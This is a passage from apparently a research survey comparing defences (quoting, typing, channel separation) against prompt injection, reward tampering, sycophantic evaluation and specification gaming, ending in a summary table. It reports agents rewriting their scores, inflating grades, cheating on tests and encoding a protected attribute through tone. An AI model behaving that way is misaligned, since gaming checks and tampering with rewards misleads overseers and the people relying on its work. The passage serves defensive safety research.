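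A well-protected test can also reject good work. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes tests that require details the task never specified, such as the exact wording of an error message, so an agent can fix the problem and still fail. Loosening the test may let wrong answers through, so someone has to check that the revised test accepts correct solutions and rejects wrong ones. Restricting the agent's access would not remove the need for that check.

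### Forbidden routes and poor measures

These results suggest the hypothesis that separation helps when a failure depends on influence the designer meant to forbid, and does little when the influence is allowed but the measure is poor. Much of the evidence fits this hypothesis. Protected scoring stopped agents from rewriting their scores, and separating a model's grade from its reward removed the part of the grade inflation that the reward had caused. But separation didn't make the remaining grades accurate, verify an applicant's experience or add the missing parts to a library.

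The hypothesis also has counterexamples, in which closing a permitted route helped. Zhong and colleagues deliberately let their agents read the tests, but hiding the tests still stopped nearly all the cheating. Farquhar and colleagues' model was supposed to write its own tests, yet MONA improved its code by changing which rewards affected the test-writing step. The second judge in Kapetanovic and colleagues' study was allowed to see the earlier label, but did better without it. We could call all of these routes forbidden after the fact, but then the hypothesis would fit any route that turned out to be worth closing, and we couldn't use it to predict which ones are.

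The loan task is a different kind of exception. The forbidden influence passed through the rewritten application, which the second step was allowed to use and needed. Typing might have worked better than separation here. If the model could pass on only numbers, such as income, expenses and loan size, it would have had much less room to convey nationality through tone. It might still have encoded nationality by altering a number, unless the system copied the numbers directly from the application.

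A better predictor of whether a defence carries over seems to be whether honest work needs the access it removes. A model doesn't need control of its reward to write a good summary, so removing that control does little harm. A programmer does benefit from seeing tests, so hiding them prevents cheating but makes honest work harder. User ratings are an even harder case, because users can give the same rating for good advice or for flattery. The company then needs a better measure, such as whether the advice turned out to be right.

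The table applies the three defences to all four failures. "Shown" means an experiment measured the effect described, including cases where the defence failed. "Argued" means there are reasons to expect the effect but no direct test, and "untested" means the idea is only a possibility.

| Failure | Quoting | Typing | Channel separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | **Shown:** reduces attacks, but adaptive attackers often get through | **Shown:** stopped every injected command in three agents, but false values can still pass | **Shown:** stopped the injections it was designed for, at a cost to tasks whose steps are in the data |
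| Reward tampering | **Untested** on its own: recording a score without using it requires a separate score for training | **Shown:** not enough, since models inflated grades limited to 0–1 | **Shown:** protected scoring stopped edits to the score, and decoupled approval reduced tampering |
| Sycophantic evaluation | **Argued:** little help, since a judge must still decide whether to believe a quoted claim | **Argued:** structured fields would drop commands but keep false claims | **Shown** for an earlier judge's label, which did less harm when withheld; **argued** to be little help against flattery |
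| Specification gaming | **Argued:** no help, since the agent need not misread any text | **Untested:** plain values might block objects that equal everything, but not hard-coded answers | **Shown:** hidden tests prevent most cheating on impossible tasks, but gaming continued with tests whose code agents couldn't read |
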